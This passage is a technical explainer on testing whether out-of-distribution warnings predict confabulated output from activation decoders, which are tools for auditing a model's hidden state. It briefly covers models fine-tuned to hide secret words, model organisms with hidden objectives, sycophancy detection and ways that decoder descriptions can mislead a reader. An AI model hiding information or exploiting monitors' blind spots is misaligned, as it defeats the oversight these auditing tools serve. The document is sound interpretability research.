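# Testing whether out-of-distribution warnings predict errors in decoded model activations

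## Activation decoders, confabulation and out-of-distribution warnings

An activation decoder is a language model that turns the internal state of another language model into readable text. Researchers build decoders to find information that shaped a model's output but doesn't appear in it. For example, a model may have learned a fact that it was also trained to hide, or its internal state may indicate that it is taking a safety test even though its output never mentions one. But decoders often produce false statements that are as fluent as the true ones.

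One proposed remedy is an automatic warning when an internal state looks unlike anything in the decoder's training data, because a decoder should be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. That may well be right, but no published study appears to have tested whether such warnings predict errors in decoded descriptions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of warning, where the experimenters know the right answer.

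### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer changes. An activation is one of these vectors, at one layer and one token position, and the target model is the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction to one kind of decoder, compares activations to neural activity in the brain, since they carry information that people cannot easily read.

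An activation $h$ can be pictured as an arrow. The proportions between its numbers determine the arrow's direction. The arrow's length, usually written $\|h\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle (AO) answers a question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the target model. To use one, an auditor runs the target model on some text and saves the activations of interest. The auditor then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer it has a vector $r$ of its own at each placeholder, and at that point the software mixes in the target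 model's activation $h$:

$$r \;\rightarrow\; r + \|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Dividing $h$ by its length gives a vector of length one, and multiplying by $\|r\|$ makes that vector as long as the oracle's own vector, $r$. For example, if $r = (5, 0)$ and $h = (30, 40)$, then $\|r\| = 5$ and $\|h\| = 50$, so the software adds $(3, 4)$ to $r$ and gets $(8, 4)$. If $h$ were ten times longer, $(300, 400)$, the software would still add $(3, 4)$.

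Matching the lengths lets one oracle accept vectors from many sources without separate tuning for each. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting $r$ at this layer, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding to $r$ instead solved this problem.

The training set holds about a million examples of three types. In about 600,000, the oracle has to predict the tokens just before or just after the activation, which needs no human labels. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification data sets, on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model's layers. Nothing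 in this mixture trains the oracle to express doubt. As a result, it often answers even when its confidence is low, which Karvonen and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text without taking a question. A second model is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start both models as copies of the target model.

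The verbalizer is the model that describes the activation. The software scales the activation to a fixed length and puts it in place of one token in a standard prompt that asks for a description. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer under study, reads this description and outputs a vector $\hat h$, its estimate of the original activation.

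An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one by listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This step may itself encourage invention, because Claude had the whole snippet but the verbalizer gets only a single vector. To imitate the summaries, the verbalizer has to write specific details whether or not the vector contains them.

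After the warm start the summaries drop out and reinforcement learning takes over. For each activation the verbalizer writes several descriptions $z$, and each earns the reward

$$-\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2,$$

the squared distance between original and reconstruction with its sign reversed. Training makes high-reward descriptions more likely, and the reconstructor meanwhile practises on the same pairs. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps to keep the text readable.

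The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The reward contains no term for truth, so a false description can score well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

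### The discarded length

Both kinds of decoder discard the activation's length. The oracle's injection rule divides by $\|h\|$, and the NLA scales every activation to length one before the verbalizer receives it. The reconstruction reward ignores length as well. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reconstructor predicts only a vector of length one. A warning that responds to length therefore measures something the decoder never receives. Two activations that point in the same direction produce the same input and the same distribution of answers, even if their lengths differ.

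A vector's length could still be informative indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues also give their oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation on the same text. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing at that token, the difference is a tiny vector and perhaps mostly noise, yet the injection rule scales it up to full strength. An auditor who knew the original length would have a reason for suspicion that the oracle can't detect. The injection rule may also change. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) altered the formula and fed in more layers, so it is worth checking what a given decoder discards before choosing a warning for it.

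### Confabulation

A confabulation is a fluent decoded claim that is false or has no support in the decoder's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from a passage about Korean historical records. The NLA's description included the false claim that the passage refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty. This made-up detail fits the passage's theme, and most of the false claims they examined were loosely related to the text in the same way.

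Others are further off. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell.

Confabulation can be defined relative to the source text or to the activation, and the two standards can disagree. Lek and colleagues check each claim against the source text and count it as a confabulation if the text contradicts it or fails to support it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines confabulations as containing details untrue of the activation. The target model might itself have associated the Korean passage with the royal annals, in which case the description would be a fair reading of the activation, although the text never mentions them. Anthropic's introduction to activation oracles describes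 the opposite mismatch. A target model may have picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle may put the clues together itself. Its answer is then true of the user but false of the target model's state. Auditors mostly care about the activation, but they can mostly check only the text.

### What "out of distribution" means for a decoder

A decoder is trained on activations from certain layers of one target model, recorded on certain kinds of text. An activation is out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those training activations, which can happen in several ways.

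- **New text.** The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues learned to predict context from web pages and chat logs. A long log of an AI agent's tool calls would be a different sort of material.
- **Another layer.** An NLA learns to read a single layer, and these oracles learn three. The vectors a few layers up or down may follow other conventions.
- **A fine-tuned target.** Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original model, then used them on copies that further training had changed.
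- **An altered vector.** An experimenter can add a concept to an activation, or subtract one activation from another. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers decoders that read such differences between two models. No text run through a single model would normally produce such a vector.

Out-of-distribution inputs don't always lead to wrong answers. Oracles recover some information from fine-tuned models they weren't trained on, which is a large part of their appeal. They can also be wrong on familiar inputs. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B to name words that fine-tuned target models were hiding. It was right 41% of the time when it read activations from three quarters of the way through the model's layers, but only 6% of the time when it read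 them from halfway. Both depths were in its training data, so a score that measured only how familiar the layer was could not distinguish them.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard way to put a number on "unlike the training data" is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a vector lies from the average of the training vectors, counting each direction in units of how much the training vectors vary along it. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), the squared distance is

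$$d^2(h) = (h - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu).$$

Take activations with only two numbers, a mean of $(0, 0)$, a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and a correlation of 0.8, so that the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(1, 1)$ has $d^2 \approx 1.1$, while $(1, -1)$ has $d^2 = 10$. Both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and each coordinate is ordinary on its own, but $(1, -1)$ is unusual because one coordinate is high while the other is low.

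The vector $(3, 3)$ also has $d^2 = 10$, so a warning based on this score would flag it as strongly as $(1, -1)$. But that warning would be due only to the vector's length, because $(3, 3)$ points in the same direction as $(1, 1)$, and an activation oracle receives the same input from both.

This happens with real networks too. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 image classifiers and traced much of the score's uneven performance to variation in vector length. In one model they examined closely, long vectors got high OOD scores and short ones got low scores whether or not the image was foreign, so foreign images with short vectors went undetected. To correct this, they scaled every vector to length one before estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. This step is also justified for a decoder that already discards length, because it makes the score depend on what the decoder receives.

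Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) popularized the score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fitted one mean for each image class, with a shared covariance, and measured the distance to the nearest class mean. Activations in general have no classes, so a decoder needs the simpler version with a single mean, which *AP-OOD* (2026) describes for text. *AP-OOD* also points out that averaging a sequence's vectors before scoring can give a strange sequence the same score as a normal one, because the two can have the same average. This mistake is easy to make with an oracle that reads ten activations at once.

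The size of $\Sigma$ is another difficulty. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and small errors in estimating them can become large errors in its inverse. *TrajGuard* (2026), which uses the distance on language-model activations to detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, first reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and then applies shrinkage, a standard correction that makes the covariance estimate more stable.

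In one of the 2018 tests by Lee and colleagues, the score detected 90.9% of images from a foreign data set while still accepting 95% of the familiar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. These figures show how well the score identified images from another dataset. A decoder's user wants to know whether an answer is false, which the test did not measure.

### Three things a warning can read

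A warning is a number that should be higher when a decoded answer is wrong. A confidence score is the same thing with its sign reversed. A confident confabulation is one that the warning under test scores as safe, and these are the errors that do the damage. Warnings differ considerably in what they measure.

**OOD scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, depend only on the activation.** Computing one takes little compute because the decoder doesn't have to generate any text first. But if an oracle answers five questions about one activation, all five answers get the same score, even if three are right and two are wrong. The same is true of the separate claims in one NLA description. At best, an auditor can use an OOD score to decide which activations to distrust.

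**The decoder's answer.** Torrielli and colleagues compared several warnings based on the answers of activation oracles. The simplest uses the probability that the oracle assigned to the words of its answer. Another asks the same question twenty times with some randomness and uses the share of the most common answer, so if fifteen of the twenty samples are "blue", the confidence is 75%. The oracle can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, or the auditor can measure how much probability it puts on fixed labels from "very low" to "very high". If the auditor has a list of possible answers, the oracle can score each one directly. They also varied the strength of the injection, from half to one and a half times the normal amount, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. All of these methods measure how strongly the decoder favors an answer, which can still be wrong. None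 of them measures how unusual the activation is.

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a reconstructor that turns the description back into a vector, so the description can be checked. The distance between that vector and the original is the reconstruction error. Several recent papers argue that a low error does not establish that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that reconstruction can depend on the wording of false claims.

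Denamganaï proves this point. Suppose we rewrite every description in a fixed code that swaps words throughout the vocabulary, such as "king" with "treaty", and give the reconstructor the key so that it decodes the text first. Every reconstruction error stays the same, but a person who reads the coded descriptions at face value gets different claims, many of them false. So no reconstruction score, however good, can show by itself that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. The proof leaves open whether reconstruction error correlates with falsehood in the NLAs people have actually trained, where the text began as ordinary English, so that has to be measured.

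Reconstruction error differs from an OOD score because it depends on the description as well as the activation. An ordinary activation can have a high error because the verbalizer wrote a poor description of it, and a second description of the same activation may have a lower error. The two measures are easy to confuse because both tend to be described as signs that the decoder can't reliably decode the activation.

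### Why the answers have to be known

Testing whether any of these warnings works requires marking the decoder's answers right or wrong, but an arbitrary activation has no known correct description to compare them with. Anthropic explains that NLA training uses reconstruction because the developers do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check a description directly. Using reconstruction to grade a warning would be circular, especially if the warning is itself a reconstruction error.

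Experimenters can check a decoder on activations for which part of the answer is known beforehand. A grader can compare claims about the input text, such as those involving the Korean annals and Di'Jonn Grizzell, with the text itself, but cannot check claims about what the target model had concluded or intended this way. For those, experimenters have to supply the answer themselves by writing the scenario, injecting the concept, or building a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known secret, belief or objective. Even then, they know only what they put into the model, not whether the fact is present in the particular activation they decode, at that layer and token. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the decoder misread the activation or that the activation did not contain the fact.

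## How a warning is scored against known answers

To score a warning, an experimenter plants a known answer or finds one to check against, decodes the activations, and grades each decoded answer as right or wrong. The experimenter then computes the warning for each decoded answer and compares the warnings with the grades.

The secret-word test of Torrielli and colleagues uses twenty words. For each word, a copy of the target model has learned to hint at the word but never to write it. Each copy processed 100 prompts such as "Hint me", and the oracle answered three differently worded questions about the activations from each prompt. Each oracle therefore gave 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 answers, and the correct answer is always the copy's secret word.

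### Grading the answers

The simplest grading rule is exact match. Torrielli and colleagues take the first of the twenty candidate words to appear in the oracle's output and compare it with the planted word. An output with no candidate word, including an empty output, counts as wrong. The rule needs no judgement and applies the same way to every confidence method.

This scoring also counts very different failures as the same error. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty words. The oracle often wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and 14% of outputs on Qwen3.6-27B were empty. An auditor can discard an empty output without a warning. But a warning that flagged only empty and generic outputs could do well in this test, even if it missed every specific, believable wrong answer. Torrielli and colleagues partly address this by splitting the errors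 into words copied from the question, words copied from the target model's prompt, and the rest, then scoring the warnings against each group separately.

Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model that compares the answer with the known truth. Bauer and colleagues caution that such judges are noisy and that several of their own measures are sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Vague answers are hard to score, because a judge can hardly mark "the model is considering how to respond" as false. When they changed the training data so that their oracle made more specific claims, its hallucination count rose at first, which they attributed to there being more claims that could be caught as false. A decoder can therefore appear more truthful by making fewer checkable claims. Giving vague answers their own label and reporting how many there are is safer than forcing them into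 "right" or "wrong".

### AUROC

The usual summary of how well a warning ranks answers is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning than a randomly chosen correct one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Take six answers, sorted from the lowest warning to the highest:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
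|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Grade | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

Three wrong and three correct answers make nine pairs. E and F each have a higher warning than all three correct answers, which accounts for six pairs. B has a higher warning only than A, which adds one. The AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie counts as half a pair, so for $n_w$ wrong answers with warnings $w_i$ and $n_c$ correct answers with warnings $c_j$,

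$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_c}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[w_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[w_i = c_j]\Big).$$

AUROC depends on the warnings only through their order, so doubling them all has no effect, and reversing the sign of a confidence score turns it into a warning with the same AUROC. Grading mistakes distort the measured AUROC. If half the answers are wrong and a judge mislabels one answer in ten at random, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. The measured AUROC can instead be too high if the judge's mistakes correlate with the warning, for example if the judge tends to accept answers with a confident tone and the warning tends to be low for them.

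Papers also use AUROC for other comparisons, so it is important to check which two groups it separates. In one test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle had to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It answered "No" by default and scored 50% accuracy, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic cases from the others with an AUROC of 0.83. That figure measures how much the oracle's output reveals about sycophancy, not how well a warning predicts the oracle's mistakes.

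### Errors among the most trusted answers

An auditor who uses a warning has to pick a threshold and trust the answers that score below it. The auditor therefore needs to know the selective error rate, which is the share of trusted answers that are wrong. In the six-answer example, a threshold of 0.4 means trusting A, B and C. One of these three is wrong, so the selective error rate is one third.

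A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate at a strict threshold. Suppose a test has 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. 45 of the wrong answers get higher warning scores than every correct one, and the other five get lower scores than every correct one. The warning ranks 45 × 50 of the 2,500 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.90, but the five answers with the lowest scores are all wrong. If the auditor keeps the 55 answers with the lowest scores, 9% are wrong. If the auditor keeps only the lowest ten, half are wrong, so a stricter threshold raises the error rate here. The five errors are confident confabulations if they are fluent claims, and they lower the AUROC by only 0.10 because it averages over all pairs.

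A filter that Bauer and colleagues tried on the secret-word task performs much better, though it misses some errors. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were correct, compared with 46.6% of all items without the filter. For every 1,000 questions, the auditor would trust about 194 answers, of which about 11 would be wrong.

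*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes another weakness of comparing methods by AUROC alone, in the context of image classifiers. Some methods change the answers as well as the scores, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. A method that adds many obvious mistakes may therefore get a better AUROC. The paper instead recommends the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective error rate over all thresholds, with lower values being better. On two image sets, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a simple baseline, but the baseline had a better AURC because it made the classifier more accurate. The same problem arises with decoders. For instance, an oracle gives different answers when it scores a list of candidate words than when it writes freely.

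### Calibration error

Auditors may also want to read a confidence score as a probability, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from this. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

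$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose five answers each have a confidence of 90% and three are correct, while five others each have a confidence of 30% and one is correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE is their average, 0.2, because the two groups are the same size.

A score can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If an oracle is right 40% of the time, a score that is always 40% has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. A Mahalanobis distance can rank answers, but it is not a probability. An experimenter can convert it into one by fitting graded examples with a curve that only rises or only falls, but this cannot improve the ranking.

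The result of this conversion depends heavily on which graded examples are used to fit the curve. Torrielli and colleagues tried it on an oracle's stated confidence, a number that carries almost no information about correctness. When they fitted the curve on a random half of the answers from the Qwen3-8B oracle and tested it on the other half, the ECE fell from 0.58 to 0.01. When they fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was still 0.22. With the random split, the curve had been fitted to the difficulty of the same words it was tested on. An auditor has no graded answers about the secret under investigation, so the split by word is the more realistic test.

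### A warning that detects only the shift

The most important trap for OOD scores arises when a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar activations. Suppose an experimenter decodes 100 answers from an unmodified model, of which 80 are correct, and 100 from a fine-tuned version, of which 20 are correct. The warning is 0 for every activation from the unmodified model and 1 for every activation from the fine-tuned one. Together there are 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, which make 10,000 pairs:

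| Wrong answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned | unmodified | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 |
| unmodified | fine-tuned | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 | 0 |
| unmodified | unmodified | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | ½ | 800 |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | ½ | 800 |

The pooled AUROC is 8,000/10,000 = 0.80. Within either model, however, every answer has the same warning, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

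This warning detects the shift between models, not the errors. It is a good reason to be wary of the fine-tuned model's answers in general, but it doesn't help an auditor who already knows that the model has changed find the 20 correct answers among the 100. Experimenters should therefore report the AUROC within each model, layer and kind of text as well as the pooled figure.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC articles and had people rate its summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources (the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail, Reddit stories, and chat dialogues). Their OOD score was the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training articles minus its distance from general web text. It separated chat dialogues from BBC articles almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. They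 compared the score with the ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Over all four sources τ was 0.336, so inputs with higher OOD scores tended to get worse summaries. Within the individual sources it was 0.015, −0.033, 0.017 and 0.133. Almost all of the pooled correlation seems to come from differences between the sources, although 100 rated summaries per source are too few to rule out a weak relation within a source.

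In the same experiment, a distance computed from the generated summary did better, reaching a τ of 0.18 to 0.31 within the three unfamiliar sources. It is not an OOD score in the sense used here, because it depends on the output. Ren and colleagues also combined this distance with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own words were according to the probabilities it assigned. The combination raised τ within the CNN and Daily Mail articles to 0.350, from 0.186 for perplexity alone, but brought no gain on BBC articles.

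In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a different kind of warning scored higher on three tasks combined than on any one of them. ReDeEP, a detector that uses a language model's internal processing to predict unsupported claims, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the full benchmark but 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64 on the individual tasks. In one task, writing prose from structured data, 86% of the answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flagged every answer in that task and no others scored 0.71. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any detector with a naive rule like this. For a decoder, the equivalent rule uses only the name of the target model and the layer.

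### OOD scores as predictors of error in earlier work

Most studies of OOD scores test whether they identify foreign inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used the known labels to simulate a detector that rejected every foreign or altered image and accepted every familiar one. When the foreign images belonged to classes the classifier had never learned, it was bound to get all of them wrong. In most of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

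When the shift was a blur, a change in brightness or a deliberate attack, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions. In one example, brighter images reduced accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting them all would discard four correct predictions for every wrong one. A detector applied to decoders is likely to have both problems, since decoders sometimes read fine-tuned models correctly and sometimes fail at layers they were trained on. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether they tested for foreign inputs or for errors.

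Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which the baseline was the highest probability that the classifier gave to any class. No published method they tested beat this baseline across a realistic range of shifts. On wildlife photographs that looked different from the training images but showed known classes, the AURC was 0.17 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.07 for the baseline. The distance did slightly better than the baseline when the images were completely unlike the training data. For a classifier of house numbers given pictures of animals and vehicles, its AURC was 0.049, compared with 0.053 for the baseline. So any OOD score for a decoder should at least have to beat the probability that the decoder gives to its own answer.

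One reason for these results is that distance does not measure error. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. The paper is about detecting foreign inputs, but the example also applies to errors, since every label the network could give a dog is wrong. A decoder could fail in the same way if fine-tuning gave the target model a secret but left its activations ordinary in most directions.

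These findings may not fully carry over to decoders, which write open-ended text, while image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. Of these experiments, only the one by Ren and colleagues scored distances against the quality of generated text. Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that detecting unfamiliar activations is enough to predict errors.

### One value per activation

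Every claim decoded from one activation gets the same OOD score, and no improvement in the distance measure can change that. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) expresses decoding as

$$z \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h),$$

which means that the description $z$ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the activation $h$. An OOD score $s(h)$ doesn't depend on $z$, so among claims from a single activation every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

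Across many activations the score can do better, but only to the extent that some activations produce more errors than others. Suppose that 80% of the claims are true in descriptions of half the activations, and 20% are true in descriptions of the other half. The best possible score based on the activation alone would rank every activation in the error-prone half above every activation in the other half. This gives the same pair count as the two-model example, so the AUROC is 0.80. If every description had the same share of true claims, the best possible AUROC would be 0.5.

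A modest AUROC for individual claims may therefore be close to the best an OOD score can achieve. A fairer evaluation would test whether the score predicts the share of false claims in each description, and would estimate the ceiling from the graded claims. Reconstruction error has a milder form of the same limit, because it gives every claim in a description the same value.

### Controls

The simplest way to check whether correct answers came from the activations is to run the decoder without them. In the secret-word test, the oracle's prompt is the same for all twenty words, so without activations it could be right at most one time in twenty. All four oracles did better than this. When the truth is easier to guess, the experimenter has to measure how often the decoder is right without activations. Lucky guesses also distort a warning's score, because they count as correct answers even though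 the activations don't support them, and a warning that rightly flags one is counted as a false alarm.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses activations from prompts unrelated to the secret, such as "What is 15 times 27?" If the oracle still names the secret often, the paper takes this as a sign of prior bias or fabrication. But fine-tuning could also have left a trace of the secret in activations on every topic. Swapping in activations from a different model organism helps distinguish these explanations. If the oracle is reading a trace, its answer should change to the other organism's secret, whereas an answer that stays the same didn't come from the activations.

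Shuffling tests whether a warning depends on the activation behind each answer. The experimenter keeps the answers and their grades but computes each warning from another answer's activation. If the AUROC hardly changes, the warning depends on something else, such as the wording of the answer. An OOD score ignores the wording, so it is more useful to shuffle activations within each target model. If the pooled AUROC is still above 0.5, the excess must come from the difference between models.

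Correct answers can also come from text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the text near the activation and answers from that text alone. If most of a test's questions can be answered this way, the test may only measure how easy the text is to guess. One check is to give an ordinary language model the text and ask it the same question. Bauer and colleagues did this with questions about why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. An oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last fifty. The second score was better than the target model's when it read the full text. In the secret-word test, the text never contains the word, so text inversion can only produce wrong answers.

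Finally, thousands of answers may amount to far fewer independent tests. The 6,000 answers of Torrielli and colleagues rest on twenty words, and the oracles' accuracy varied about tenfold from one word to another. With $m$ answers per word and a correlation $\rho$ between the grades of answers about the same word, $N$ answers say as much about overall accuracy as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $m = 300$ and a correlation of just 0.1, the 6,000 answers are worth about 194.

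Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty words at random, allowing repeats, kept all 300 answers for each word drawn, and recalculated the results. They did this 1,000 times, and then again while also resampling the prompts and the questions. The main comparisons between methods came out the same way in at least 98% of the draws. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a few particular words, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for secrets that are not single words.

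## Synthetic scenarios and injected concepts

An experimenter who writes every fact in the target model's input can grade decoded claims exactly, without a judge. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto did this with short stories built from a template. A program fills five slots in each story at random: a name (20 options), a place (12), an object (12), an activity (8) and an ending (8). The target model is a small eight-layer network that Dingeto trained from scratch on 120,000 of these stories. An NLA then describes the target model's activation at one fixed position in each story, halfway through the network.

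The target model reads from left to right, so the activation can contain only information from the text up to the reading position. The name comes before this position and appears again later in the story, so the target model has to retain it. The place and the object also come before it but are never mentioned again, so the activation may no longer contain them. The activity and the ending come only afterwards, so any claim about them is a guess. A second scenario, set in a marketplace, has a customer, a shop and an item before the reading position and a payment and an outcome after it.

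In every run, the NLA confidently named a value for every slot. It named retained values correctly 44% to 96% of the time, depending on the run, and faded ones 15% to 26% of the time. For values that the target model had not yet seen, it did no better than chance. In one run on 400 stories, 733 of the 1,200 claims about names, places and objects were false. So were 698 of the 800 claims about activities and endings, where picking at random from eight options would give about 700 errors.

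Unfamiliar activations cannot explain these errors. The test stories come from the same template and word lists as the NLA's training stories, so a perfect OOD detector would accept all 400 and flag none of the 1,431 false claims. Dingeto did not compute an OOD score, and a distance-based score might still help predict errors even among familiar activations.

The design encourages some of the guessing. The NLA's warm start used descriptions of whole stories, so the verbalizer learned to fill in all five slots, including two it could not read. A decoder that writes free text can leave out a detail, so these error rates are a poor guide to how often decoders for large models confabulate. Still, the experiment shows that a decoder can confabulate heavily on entirely familiar inputs.

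### The claim-flip test

To score each claim in a description separately, Dingeto changes one claim at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The measure starts from the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h(z)$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If $f$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other stories, the reconstruction score of a description $z$ is

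$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat h(z), h) - f}{1 - f},$$

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a claim $c$, let $z_{\neg c}$ be the same description with only that claim replaced by a false alternative, such as one place name for another. The drop is

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

With $f = 0.2$, a flip that lowers the cosine from 0.92 to 0.84 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, a drop of 0.1. A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, for example 0.05. Being grounded means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim's wording. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter, and in one of the stories the two come apart almost completely:

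| Slot | True value | Stated value | Drop after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The whole description scored 0.94. An auditor who treated a small drop as a warning would distrust the one true claim, "Mia", and trust three of the four false ones. Only "shell" ranks as riskier than "Mia", so the AUROC within this description is 1/4.

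The test also depends on edits that change only the intended detail. In the stories, a program can swap one listed word for another, but in free text a language model has to write the edit. Dingeto checked two models that did this and found that one often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims appear about seven times as grounded as they were.

### Private codes

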